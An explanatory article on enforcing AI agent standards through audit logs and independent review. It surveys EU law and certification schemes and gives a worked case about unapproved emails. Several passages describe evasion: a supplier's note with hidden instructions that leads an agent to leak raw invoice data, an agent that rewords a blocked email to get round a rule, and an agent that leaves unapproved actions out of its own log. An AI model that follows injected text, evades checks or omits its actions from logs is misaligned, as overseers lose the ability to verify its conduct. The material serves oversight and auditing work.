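# Audit logging and independent review as ways to enforce AI agent standards

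## What does it mean to enforce an AI agent standard through logs and reviews?

Audit logging and independent review are two methods for checking whether an AI agent, and the organisation that runs it, meet a written standard. An audit log is a time-ordered record of the agent's actions and their context, which the organisation keeps so that others can check them later. In an independent review, people who neither built the agent nor run it compare the log with the standard and report whether the agent and the organisation met the requirements. Some reviewers are more independent than others. Enforcing the standard means detecting departures from it and responding to them.

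### Agents, operators and standards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. While a chatbot only produces text, an agent can also send that text to someone, change a booking or delete a file. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives it tools, and says such systems can run "with little to no human oversight".

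A company might use an agent to answer its customers. When an employee forwards a complaint, the agent looks up the customer's record, drafts a reply and emails it. The language model at the centre of the agent does not access the database or the mail system directly. It produces text requesting a lookup, and the harness, the software that runs the agent, carries out the lookup and returns the result. The model then produces a request to send an email, and the harness carries that out too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent by this loop and uses a separate term, "scaffold", for the additional software that gives the model particular tools. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, use "harness" for the whole layer between the model's output and the outside world, including permissions, approval steps and records. The wider usage suits a discussion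 of auditing because the software that sends the email usually also writes the log entry about it.

The company in this example is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and answers for its conduct. A standard binds the operator only if something else makes it binding, such as a law that refers to it, a contract with a customer or the operator's own public promise. The European Union's regulation on standardisation (2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The guidelines planned under NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) are voluntary too. People also use "standard" more loosely for legal requirements and a company's internal policies, and checking works in much the same way for all of these.

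### The five links of enforcement

Enforcement through logs and reviews runs through five links:

1. Requirement: someone states what the agent or its operator must do.
2. Record: the harness, or another system, records what the agent did.
3. Review: someone with a degree of independence compares the record with the requirement.
4. Finding: the reviewer writes down that the operator did not meet the requirement, or could not show that it had.
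5. Consequence: someone with power over the operator acts on the finding.

The division draws on two traditions, certification and the study of government. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, has entries for the stated requirement, the audit, the decision, and the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on European governance, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

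If the company's only rule is that the agent must handle customer data responsibly, a reviewer with a perfect log still could not decide whether a given email broke it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that even a more promising statement, "a person approves every external email", is too loose because it doesn't specify the policy version, the period or the records that would settle whether it is true. Zhao replaces it with the claim that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person approved the recipient and the attachment before sending. A reviewer can check this claim, but it no longer covers emails without attachments. The auditor and the operator also have to agree on the rule for deciding before they open the records. Otherwise the operator can reinterpret the requirement to fit the log.

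Some requirements are hard to check automatically. The framework in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers only rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. It leaves out rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. To check whether an agent's email broke that kind of rule, a person has to read it.

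Without a record of the run, a reviewer has little more than the agent's settings to go on. These may show that the agent could email any address and that an approval step was in place, but, as Zhao points out, only a record of the run shows what the agent did. Losing part of the record is nearly as much of a problem. In a teaching case Zhao invented, a storage migration destroys an hour of the approval log, and one email from that hour has no approval in any surviving record. Either nobody approved the email or the evidence of its approval was lost. Zhao judges the email "undecidable" and counts the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

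A full log does not enforce a standard by itself. Shi and DiFranzo treat a log as evidence used in a procedure for holding someone to account, not as the procedure itself. Bovens makes a similar point about open government, where publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will examine it. In 63 public research papers, manuals, governance documents and similar sources, Shi and DiFranzo found clearly visible records of the agent's actions in 37, an independent check on the results in 4, and a way to recover from a wrong action in 2. The counts suggest that outsiders can learn little about independent checks or recovery. They do not measure how common these controls are in practice, because Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents rich in technical detail and companies may have controls that they do not publish.

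Findings need to be written down. If the reviewer only mentions an unapproved email to the engineer who looks after the agent, the engineer may fix the fault, but neither the next reviewer nor anyone with the power to act will know of it. The reviewer also has to deal with doubt when writing a finding. ISO/IEC defines a decision as a conclusion that fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated". Under that definition, the email from the lost hour can count against the company when it seeks a certificate, even though no one can prove that the email was sent without approval. Zhao would not report a violation on the same facts. These positions are consistent because a certificate requires proof that the company conformed, while an accusation requires proof that it did not. Reviewers who confuse the two will mislead their readers.

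According to Bovens, the possibility of sanctions, even if they are never used, separates accountability from "non-committal provision of information". Someone other than the reviewer can impose them. Ombudsmen and many public audit offices can only expose problems and recommend changes, and parliament then applies the pressure. In the email example, a certification body (an organisation that audits others against a standard and issues certificates) could suspend the company's certificate, a customer could end a contract, or management could take away the agent's permission to email outsiders.

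*Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) offers a stricter test from computer science. It defines a party as accountable for obeying a policy if every violation carries some non-zero probability of actual or possible punishment. Punishment must leave the violator worse off than if it had not committed the violation. If skipping approvals saves a company €10,000 and the only result is a €5,000 fine, the company is still €5,000 better off, so under this definition it has not been punished. The definition rules out arrangements in which this is the only possible result, but only evidence can show how far audits deter violations in practice.

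### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues begin with an almost identical email. An agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends a message on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the message disclosed information it should not have. The company must then establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

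They distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what the agent did, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. A company may never audit an auditable agent, and even a thorough audit may not be able to determine whether an agent's emails went to the right people if its log omits the recipients.

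Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is convincing as a statement of what an auditor needs, and it means that developers have to build auditability in before deployment, because no one can later recover details that were not recorded. But an auditable agent does not necessarily have an accountable operator. Nian and colleagues define accountability by the verdict and the assignment of responsibility, whereas the definitions in Bovens and in Feigenbaum and colleagues both include the prospect of consequences. Under these stricter definitions, a company that could reconstruct every email but faced no penalty for any of them would not be accountable. Zhao also limits the auditor's verdict to the stated policy, leaving legal compliance and liability to a separate judgement.

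### Checking afterwards and blocking beforehand

Software can also enforce a rule by blocking actions that break it. A program between the model and the tools checks each request before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Nian and colleagues report a test of one such program, Aegis, which comes from members of the same group. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless requests (1.2 per cent). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is trivial next to the second or more that a language model typically takes to respond, so the technique is practical. But a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how well Aegis would stop attackers who adapt. Also, at the same rate of false alarms, an agent making 10,000 legitimate requests a day would have about 120 of them wrongly stopped or delayed.

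Blocking can stop an email from being sent, which an audit cannot do. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an approval step after the message has gone out records consent too late, and a review the following month is later still. However, the blocking program has to decide immediately, using only the information available then. Feigenbaum and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with copyright. A seller of digital works cannot tell in advance which buyers will make illegal copies, so anti-copying software restricts all of them, including those with a lawful use in mind. Publishers of printed books sold them without locks and sued large-scale pirates afterwards. Similarly, an email containing an account number may be the answer the customer asked for or a leak to somebody using the customer's name, and a rule broad enough to stop every leak would also stop the answers. A later reviewer has more information,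 including the complaint and the pattern across a month of emails, but cannot recall the message.

Asking a person to approve every step is a poor solution. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant prompts lead to fatigue and superficial consent, and would instead concentrate human attention on actions that are consequential and hard to reverse.

Even when a program successfully blocks forbidden actions, reviewers still need a log. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent then changes the content and gets a person's approval for a second attempt. If the log contains only the successful email, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. The blocking program can supply the missing evidence by recording its refusals as well as its approvals, as Aegis does. Feigenbaum and colleagues also regard prevention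 and later accountability as complementary. For the email agent, it would be sensible to block actions that are plainly forbidden and hard to undo, and to leave questions of judgement to a reviewer.

### Procedures, tests and conduct

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an audit can be of a management system, a process, a product or a service. Reviewers of the email agent may therefore be looking at quite different things, all called audits.

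An auditor may review the company's procedures, asking whether it has an approval rule, has told its staff about the rule and has put someone in charge of reading the log. This kind of review can expose a weakness before any harm occurs, and it covers the people around the agent as well as the software. But the agent may send an unapproved email even when the company's procedures are all in order.

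Reviewers may instead test the agent by giving a copy of it prepared requests and watching what it does. They can stage situations that might not arise in an ordinary month, such as a customer's message urging the agent to skip the approval step. The result applies only to the version and conditions tested. Zhao lists transfer to a new deployment among the things an evaluation cannot establish, and giving the agent a new tool or access to a wider set of customer records makes the deployment partly new.

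A review of actual conduct starts from the log of real work, such as all the emails the agent sent in March, and looks for an approval matching each one. Only this type of review can establish what the agent did to real customers. It depends entirely on the quality of the records, and it covers only the situations that came up.

ISO/IEC make a related distinction between verification, which can confirm a claim about past events, and validation, which assesses whether a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The March log can support a verified claim about March, but it is weaker evidence about what to expect in April, particularly if the company has since replaced the model. A new test would be more useful for that purpose. In practice the work overlaps, since an auditor of procedures may well check some log entries to see whether staff follow the approval rule.

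A certificate may rest on any of these examinations. ISO/IEC defines certification as a third party's statement that specified requirements have been fulfilled. Each statement has a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. A sound certificate for the company's management system can cover none of the agent's individual emails. A customer who wants to know whether a person approved last month's messages needs a certificate or audit report that includes those messages in its scope.

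## What do current standards and laws require?

As of December 2026, no European logging rule applies to the company with the email agent. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires logs only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and those duties have not started. Most other instruments are voluntary. The one most specific to agents is AIUC-1, a certification standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines certification with insurance. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, has a draft requirement on AI logs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a technical specification rather than a governance standard, but it affects what a reviewer will find because many harnesses use it to connect agents to tools.

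| Instrument | Who must log | What | For how long | Tamper evidence | Who reviews | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers build logging in; providers and operators keep the logs they control | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; fixed fields only for remote biometric identification | At least six months | Not required | The provider itself for most listed uses; an outside body for some biometric systems and products; authorities on request | Before sale and after a substantial modification |
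| AIUC-1 | Organisations seeking a certificate | System activity, such as inputs, processing steps and outputs | An "appropriate" period | Optional | An accredited audit firm; AIUC issues the certificate | Audit every year, technical tests at least every three months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt the control | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | The organisation decides | Not required | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate | Every year, with full renewal every three years |
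| HITRUST (draft) | Organisations under assessment | Exact inputs and outputs, with their context | The organisation's own policy | The organisation's own policy | An external assessor | Every one or two years |
| MCP (November 2025 version) | Nobody; a recommendation to client software | Tool use | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody | Never |

Four of the five standards and laws require a log, but none requires it to be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader could detect later changes. They differ much more on whether an outsider must review the log.

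### Which agents the law covers

The AI Act separates providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it. A deployer is roughly what the previous section called an operator. A system can be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, hiring, credit or law enforcement, or if it is a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An agent that answers customers' complaints falls under neither annex, but the same agent would normally be high-risk if the company used it to screen job applicants.

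The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Older copies of the Act may still show the 2026 date, as a Future of Life Institute page on Article 19 does.

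The amended Act also exempts many systems already in use. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logs that the high-risk rules require, if its design changes little. But developers often replace an agent's underlying model, and if authorities treat that as a significant change, few agents will stay exempt for long.

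The regulation took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and the European Commission must now write equivalent duties into the machinery rules. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these duties include keeping logs and should apply by 2 August 2028.

Outside these categories, an operator keeps logs because a customer, an insurer or its own management wants them. Governments can also set rules for their own use of AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a technical standard in 2025 that requires government agencies to make their AI systems auditable from end to end.

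### What goes into the log, and how long it stays there

The EU AI Act's main logging rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and oversee its operation. The Act prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention tool calls, recipients or approvals, so the provider of a recruitment agent has to work out which events are relevant.

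Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that by June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for public enquiry. National bodies can still ask for substantial changes at enquiry, whereas a final draft normally faces only a vote and editorial corrections. In September 2026, StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, still showed a final draft. DIN, the German standards body, uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 for the international text on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, and lists the European version as a final draft.

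ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging for AI systems in general. According to a summary by VDE, the German electrotechnical association, three kinds of event trigger a log entry: routine operation, automated monitoring, and intervention by a person. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* adds that the draft covers secure storage, access controls and access for third parties. The European document, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), addresses the Act directly. Its table of contents includes requirements for choosing which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, and storing and retaining logs. Continual reassessment would suit agents well, since an operator that gives the email agent a calendar tool also needs to start logging appointments.

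CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, plan to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. The main legal benefit of following the standard is that authorities presume a system meets the corresponding part of the Act, but they do so only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 42001 is already available, but it is less demanding about logs than its reputation might suggest. Control A.6.2.8 requires an organisation to decide at which stages of a system's life it will record event logs, and these must at least include when the system is in use. The control is in an annex, and an organisation can omit it by justifying the omission in writing. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, sensibly advises customers to log decisions, changes and how exceptions are handled, but the control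 leaves those choices to the organisation. European bodies have also adopted the standard, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) records a Slovenian edition from May 2026. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

AIUC-1 has a separate requirement for logging, E015. *Log model activity*, an entry in myctrl.tools' third-party catalogue of compliance controls, gives its text as of April 2026. E015 is mandatory for every agent under certification and is checked every 12 months. Its core parts include capturing enough activity to investigate an incident and explain the agent's behaviour, and storing the logs with retention periods, access controls and sensitive data removed. A different requirement, D003.3, covers records of tool calls, which a reviewer would need to find out what the email agent sent. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so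 the wording and numbering may have changed since.

HITRUST's draft is more specific about what to log. It calls for the exact input and output, along with details such as the requesting account and the model version. This log would preserve the instructions that the email agent's model sent to the harness. It would be weaker evidence that the message arrived, because the draft covers traffic to and from the model, not events in the mail system.

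MCP leaves the biggest gap. The November 2025 version of its specification recommends that client software log tool use for audit purposes, but defines no format or retention period for the records. MCP also has a feature called logging, which lets a tool's server send messages to the client, but the server decides what to send and the messages are mainly useful for debugging. Two companies could both follow MCP and give an auditor records that have almost nothing in common, or no records at all.

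Logs can also fail to identify which agent acted. If five agents share one account, even a perfectly kept log may show only that one of them sent an email. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working-group draft called AIMS on how an agent proves its identity to other software. The draft is unfinished and not binding.

The AI Act's retention rules cover only logs under an organisation's control. Providers must keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. When a supplier hosts the harness, the operator may hold almost no logs and so have little to retain. The amended Act requires providers to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access they need, but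 it exempts publicly available tools under free and open-source licences, which developers often use to build agents.

Six months is also shorter than the time that may pass before an auditor or regulator reads the log. An operator that deletes entries after six months and is audited every December can show the auditor only the entries from the second half of the year. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for AI, can penalise an infringement up to five years after it occurs. It can order a company to keep records, but not to recover records that the company lawfully deleted before the order arrived.

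### Protection from the operator

A log needs protection from outsiders who might break in and change it, and from the organisation that keeps it, which might change it after an embarrassing complaint, for example. Access controls work reasonably well against outsiders and most employees, but they do little against the organisation as a whole, because its own administrators decide who has access.

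A third part of AIUC-1's E015 describes controls that make logs "tamper-evident and independently verifiable", so that an auditor could notice gaps, omissions and changes in order. Examples include write-once storage and cryptographic hashes of the entries. But these controls are "supplemental", and the text presents them as optional. Human approval is also supplemental. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, describes the case of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence includes the settings that limit which tools the agent may use, transaction limits, and records of tool calls. It includes human approval for sensitive actions only "where selected as a supplemental control". A company could therefore hold a valid AIUC-1 certificate with neither an approval step nor a tamper-evident log. A customer who cares about either can ask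 which supplemental controls the audit covered.

The AI Act has no equivalent, even as an option. Its cybersecurity article covers unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, not a provider editing its own records. A company that gives authorities misleading information risks a fine, but this deters only if someone can detect the falsehood. HITRUST's draft leaves the protection of logs to the policy of the organisation, which has the most reason to alter them. The logging control in ISO/IEC 42001 does not require tamper evidence. The secure storage and access controls in the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 should help, though they mainly protect against people who lack permission.

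None of these standards or laws makes tamper evidence compulsory for any agent. A practical argument for leaving it optional is that a universal rule would add costs for companies with little reason to falsify their logs, such as a small company whose agent books meeting rooms. The argument is much weaker for agents that move money or reject job applicants.

### Who has to read the log

Whether an outsider checks a high-risk system depends on its use. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires "internal control" for most Annex III systems, including those for hiring, education and credit. The provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation, without a notified body (a certification body that a member state has designated to do assessments under EU law). The developer of a recruitment agent will therefore judge for itself whether the agent's logging is good enough.

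Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. A provider of these systems may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. If the standards arrive late, more biometric systems will therefore need outside assessment, but recruitment agents will still use internal control. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

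Products under Annex I, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, and the assessment must include the AI requirements. The 2026 amendment clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not in itself require a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. The Act therefore requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems and some products.

Even a notified body does most of its work before the system goes on sale. No log of real use exists at that point, so the body can check that the system is able to record events but not what it later does to patients or travellers. Periodic audits of the provider's quality management come later, and the amendment applies these to Annex I products too. They concern the provider's procedures, although an auditor may well look at logs.

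After a system is sold, authorities may read its logs but are not required to. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 21* gives a competent authority access on a reasoned request, but only to logs that the provider controls. The amendment gives the AI Office stronger powers over systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions. AI Office officials can enter premises, copy records, demand explanations on the spot and appoint independent auditors. These powers would usually cover an AI laboratory that sells an agent built on its own model, while a company that builds an agent on another firm's model would normally answer to a national authority.

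Certification makes outside review of logs more regular, but only for organisations that choose it. A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without hiring an outside auditor. If it wants an accredited certificate, the certification body must meet ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for such bodies, including what auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. The general rules provide for a visit at least once a year and full recertification every three years. BSI, a certification body, is accredited for this work by the national accreditation bodies of the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Auditors certify the management system, so they review log entries only as samples.

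AIUC-1 comes closest to requiring an outsider to examine the agent itself. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, auditing and certification for agents together. AIUC writes the standard and issues the certificates, but other firms do the audits. Schellman was the first audit firm AIUC authorised. Sensiba, another audit firm, describes gathering technical, legal and operational evidence, comparing it with the requirements and sending a report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. BSI audits the operational controls. The agent also undergoes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it leak data, misuse tools or follow instructions hidden in the material it reads.

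In a separate announcement, Sensiba states that AIUC-1 is the only certification for agents that requires an accredited auditor to review "production code, configuration and logs", and that the agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba sells these audits, so its claim that AIUC-1 is the only such certification deserves some caution. Under E015, a screenshot of the logging settings or a few example entries may be enough evidence, without a full reading of the log. A screenshot shows only that logging was on when someone took it.

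The certificates are nevertheless becoming part of ordinary business assurance. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a partnership. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established framework for accountants' reports on a service company's controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). This could strengthen the review of conduct, because one form of SOC 2 report covers how controls operated over a period, often several months, and requires an accountant to test records from across that period.

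Software suppliers have been among the first to obtain certificates. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) lists certificates for Fieldguide, whose agents work for auditors, in May and for BlackLine, which sells agents for financial operations, in November. If the company with the email agent rents it from a certified supplier, the certificate covers what the supplier submitted for audit. It may not cover the company's own approval rule, the customer records the company connected to the agent, or the logs the company keeps.

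AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certification both require an outside auditor, but neither requires the auditor to read more than a selection of the logs. The AI Act leaves review of most listed uses to the provider unless an authority asks.

### How quickly a review goes out of date

Agents change faster than most things that organisations certify. An operator can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or add a tool in an afternoon. Fin, which sells a customer service agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and remains valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. Quarterly testing is better than a yearly visit, but if the supplier adds a payment tool the day after a test, customers could use it for nearly three months before an outside tester tries to abuse it. The logging requirement is still checked yearly, so a fault in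 the log could last longer.

The AI Act requires a provider to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, rather than on a fixed schedule. Changes to a learning system don't require a repeat if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. For a recruitment agent, the repeat is another self-assessment, and the provider is also usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

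AIUC has proposed combining the two approaches. Its submission to the Financial Stability Board lists changes that should prompt a new, targeted review, including a different model, new tools, wider permissions, and changes to monitoring or logging. Changes to monitoring or logging would matter most to an auditor. If an operator turns off part of its log in February, a December audit would lack evidence it needs, and only a review in February could correct the problem. AIUC offered the list as advice to financial institutions and regulators.

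## What must a log contain to settle whether an agent conformed?

Current standards and laws leave most of a log's contents to the operator, which needs some other way to decide what to record. Zhao starts from the claim that a reviewer will later have to check. A claim about an agent is auditable if four things are settled before anyone gives a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
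- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Zhao adapts this from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that requires accountants to ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept an engagement. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before the auditor opens any logs. It matters who writes the log because an agent often records its own actions and approvals, and a record that the agent cannot edit is better evidence.

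### Three verdicts

An auditor who checks such a claim can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records include every action covered by the claim, and each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records are not enough for either verdict, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the auditor also has to know that the approvals log is complete for the period.

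Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose an agent sent 400 emails in March, and the operator claims that a person approved every one. If a complete approvals log has no entry for one of them, the claim is false, regardless of the other 399. To support the claim, the auditor needs an approval for each of the 400 emails and evidence that the agent sent no others. If 399 were approved and one is in doubt, the claim is undecidable.

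Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never rule out an unapproved email that the agent didn't log. If an agent sends two approved emails and logs both, its log is the same whether or not it also sent a third email without approval and left it out. An auditor who reads only that log and answers "supported" could therefore be wrong. The proof assumes that the agent and its team may omit actions but never invent them, and that outside systems that keep logs, such as a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. Real gateways can fail, and the agent's operator often runs them.

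This test is stricter than the one accountants apply, because Zhao sets aside sampling and materiality, the threshold below which an error is too small to matter. One unapproved email in 100,000 contradicts a claim that a person approved every email. An operator that expects occasional failures would do better to claim that a person approved at least 99 per cent of emails, and to agree on a rule for checking this claim.

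It can be reasonable to block an agent's action without knowing whether it breaks a rule, but an auditor needs proof before reporting a violation. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that checks an agent's action before it runs and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In the version they tested, the system blocked unknown actions as well as violations. This makes sense for a program that can hold an email until someone supplies the missing information.

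### Five dimensions of a usable record

Nian and colleagues break auditability down into five dimensions and give two metrics for each. The table lists one of the two.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the auditor can identify |
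| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | Share of rules that the auditor can decide from the log |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions that the auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started the task |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Level of protection: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed |

A log can score well on one metric and badly on a related one. Suppose an agent queries a customer database ten times and the log has an entry for each query, so the log's action coverage is 100 per cent. If the auditor needs the time, tool, query and returned data to reconstruct what happened, but each entry contains only the time and tool, the log's "record fidelity" is 50 per cent. Similarly, a log that covers nine of a run's ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also measure the size of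 the gap. Even then, an auditor may not know whether a missing phase never happened or the harness failed to record it.

An auditor cannot calculate most of these figures from the log alone. To know what share of the agent's actions the log records, the auditor has to know how many actions the agent took. The metrics are therefore easiest to use in a test where the developer already knows everything the agent did. Nian and colleagues did not carry out a complete audit of a deployed system using all five dimensions, and they do not say what scores would be good enough.

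### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Policy checkability is based on a proposition that Nian and colleagues prove about log format. If deciding a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the auditor cannot decide the rule, however many entries there are.

To reach a verdict, the auditor combines everything in the relevant entries and compares it with what the rule requires. If the harness never records recipients, more entries in the same format will not supply them. This omission affects every rule about recipients, such as a list of approved addresses, a ban on emailing competitors or a requirement for a second approval before writing to a journalist.

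Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it gives operators a simple test. Before deploying an agent, they can list the fields that each rule needs and check that the log has them. The field can come from any relevant entry, so an approval that names the recipient may make up for an email entry that doesn't. The proposition is slightly too strict for rules with several conditions. If a rule requires both an approval and an internal recipient, an auditor who establishes that there was no approval has found a violation without knowing the recipient.

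The missing information is often a category or a connection, and not something the agent typed into a tool. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers a basic log that records only what action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. Such a log cannot settle any of these questions:

- Did protected data leave the organisation? The auditor needs the category of the data and whether the destination was external.
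- Could a person have intervened? The auditor needs to know who had the authority to stop the action and how much time they had.
- Did an information barrier hold? The auditor needs a link between what one agent read and what another sent.
- Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? The auditor needs its scope, its expiry and any withdrawal.

For the information barrier, Janssen imagines one agent that is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another that is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Both act within their permissions. The barrier fails only if information from the documents reaches the message, and two log entries, one for reading and one for sending, do not establish whether this happened.

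The same problem can arise with a single agent. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To find the violation, a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from, so the researchers' monitor tracks the sources of every file the agent creates. In a test, it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. But a legitimate file of totals would also have the raw invoices among its sources, because the agent has to add them up, so the reviewer would still need to know what the agent did with them.

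Janssen argues from logic. The report includes a plan for an experiment in which three panels of experts would get logs with different amounts of this information, but it has no results. Janssen also claims only that these additions are necessary, not that they are sufficient, since an entry can have every field filled in and still be false.

### One claim and four emails

In Zhao's teaching case with the lost approval log, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditor checks this claim only for March emails with attachments, under version 3 of policy P-7.

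P-7 requires a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a code computed from the file that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient, so people can approve a batch at once.

The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs every delivery and independently calculates the attachment's hash. Zhao examines the claim under five different states of the evidence.

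An auditor who has only the agent's configuration cannot settle the March claim. The auditor should still report that the configuration lets the agent email any domain, even though its task involves only one outside lawyer.

Three records match for the email in tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant for it. According to the authorisation server, a user approved that grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March, for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, and its own hash of the attachment matches. The email met P-7, but the March claim still needs the same evidence for every other email.

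**Confirmation but no grant (tx-23).** On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation click from the chat interface but no grant, and the authorisation server's log has no grant for the email either. If the server's log is complete, tx-23 broke the policy, which contradicts the March claim.

**A missing record (tx-31).** This email dates from the hour missing from the server's log. The agent's own entry doesn't name a grant or include the identifier that would link it to other records, so reviewers can't determine whether the email conformed.

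**An email missing from the log.** The agent's signed log passes verification, but it contains three emails and the gateway recorded four. No grant matches the fourth. It is another violation if the agent sent it, but people can use the same account, and an email that a person sent is outside the claim. The gateway did not record which program sent it, so this email is undecidable too.

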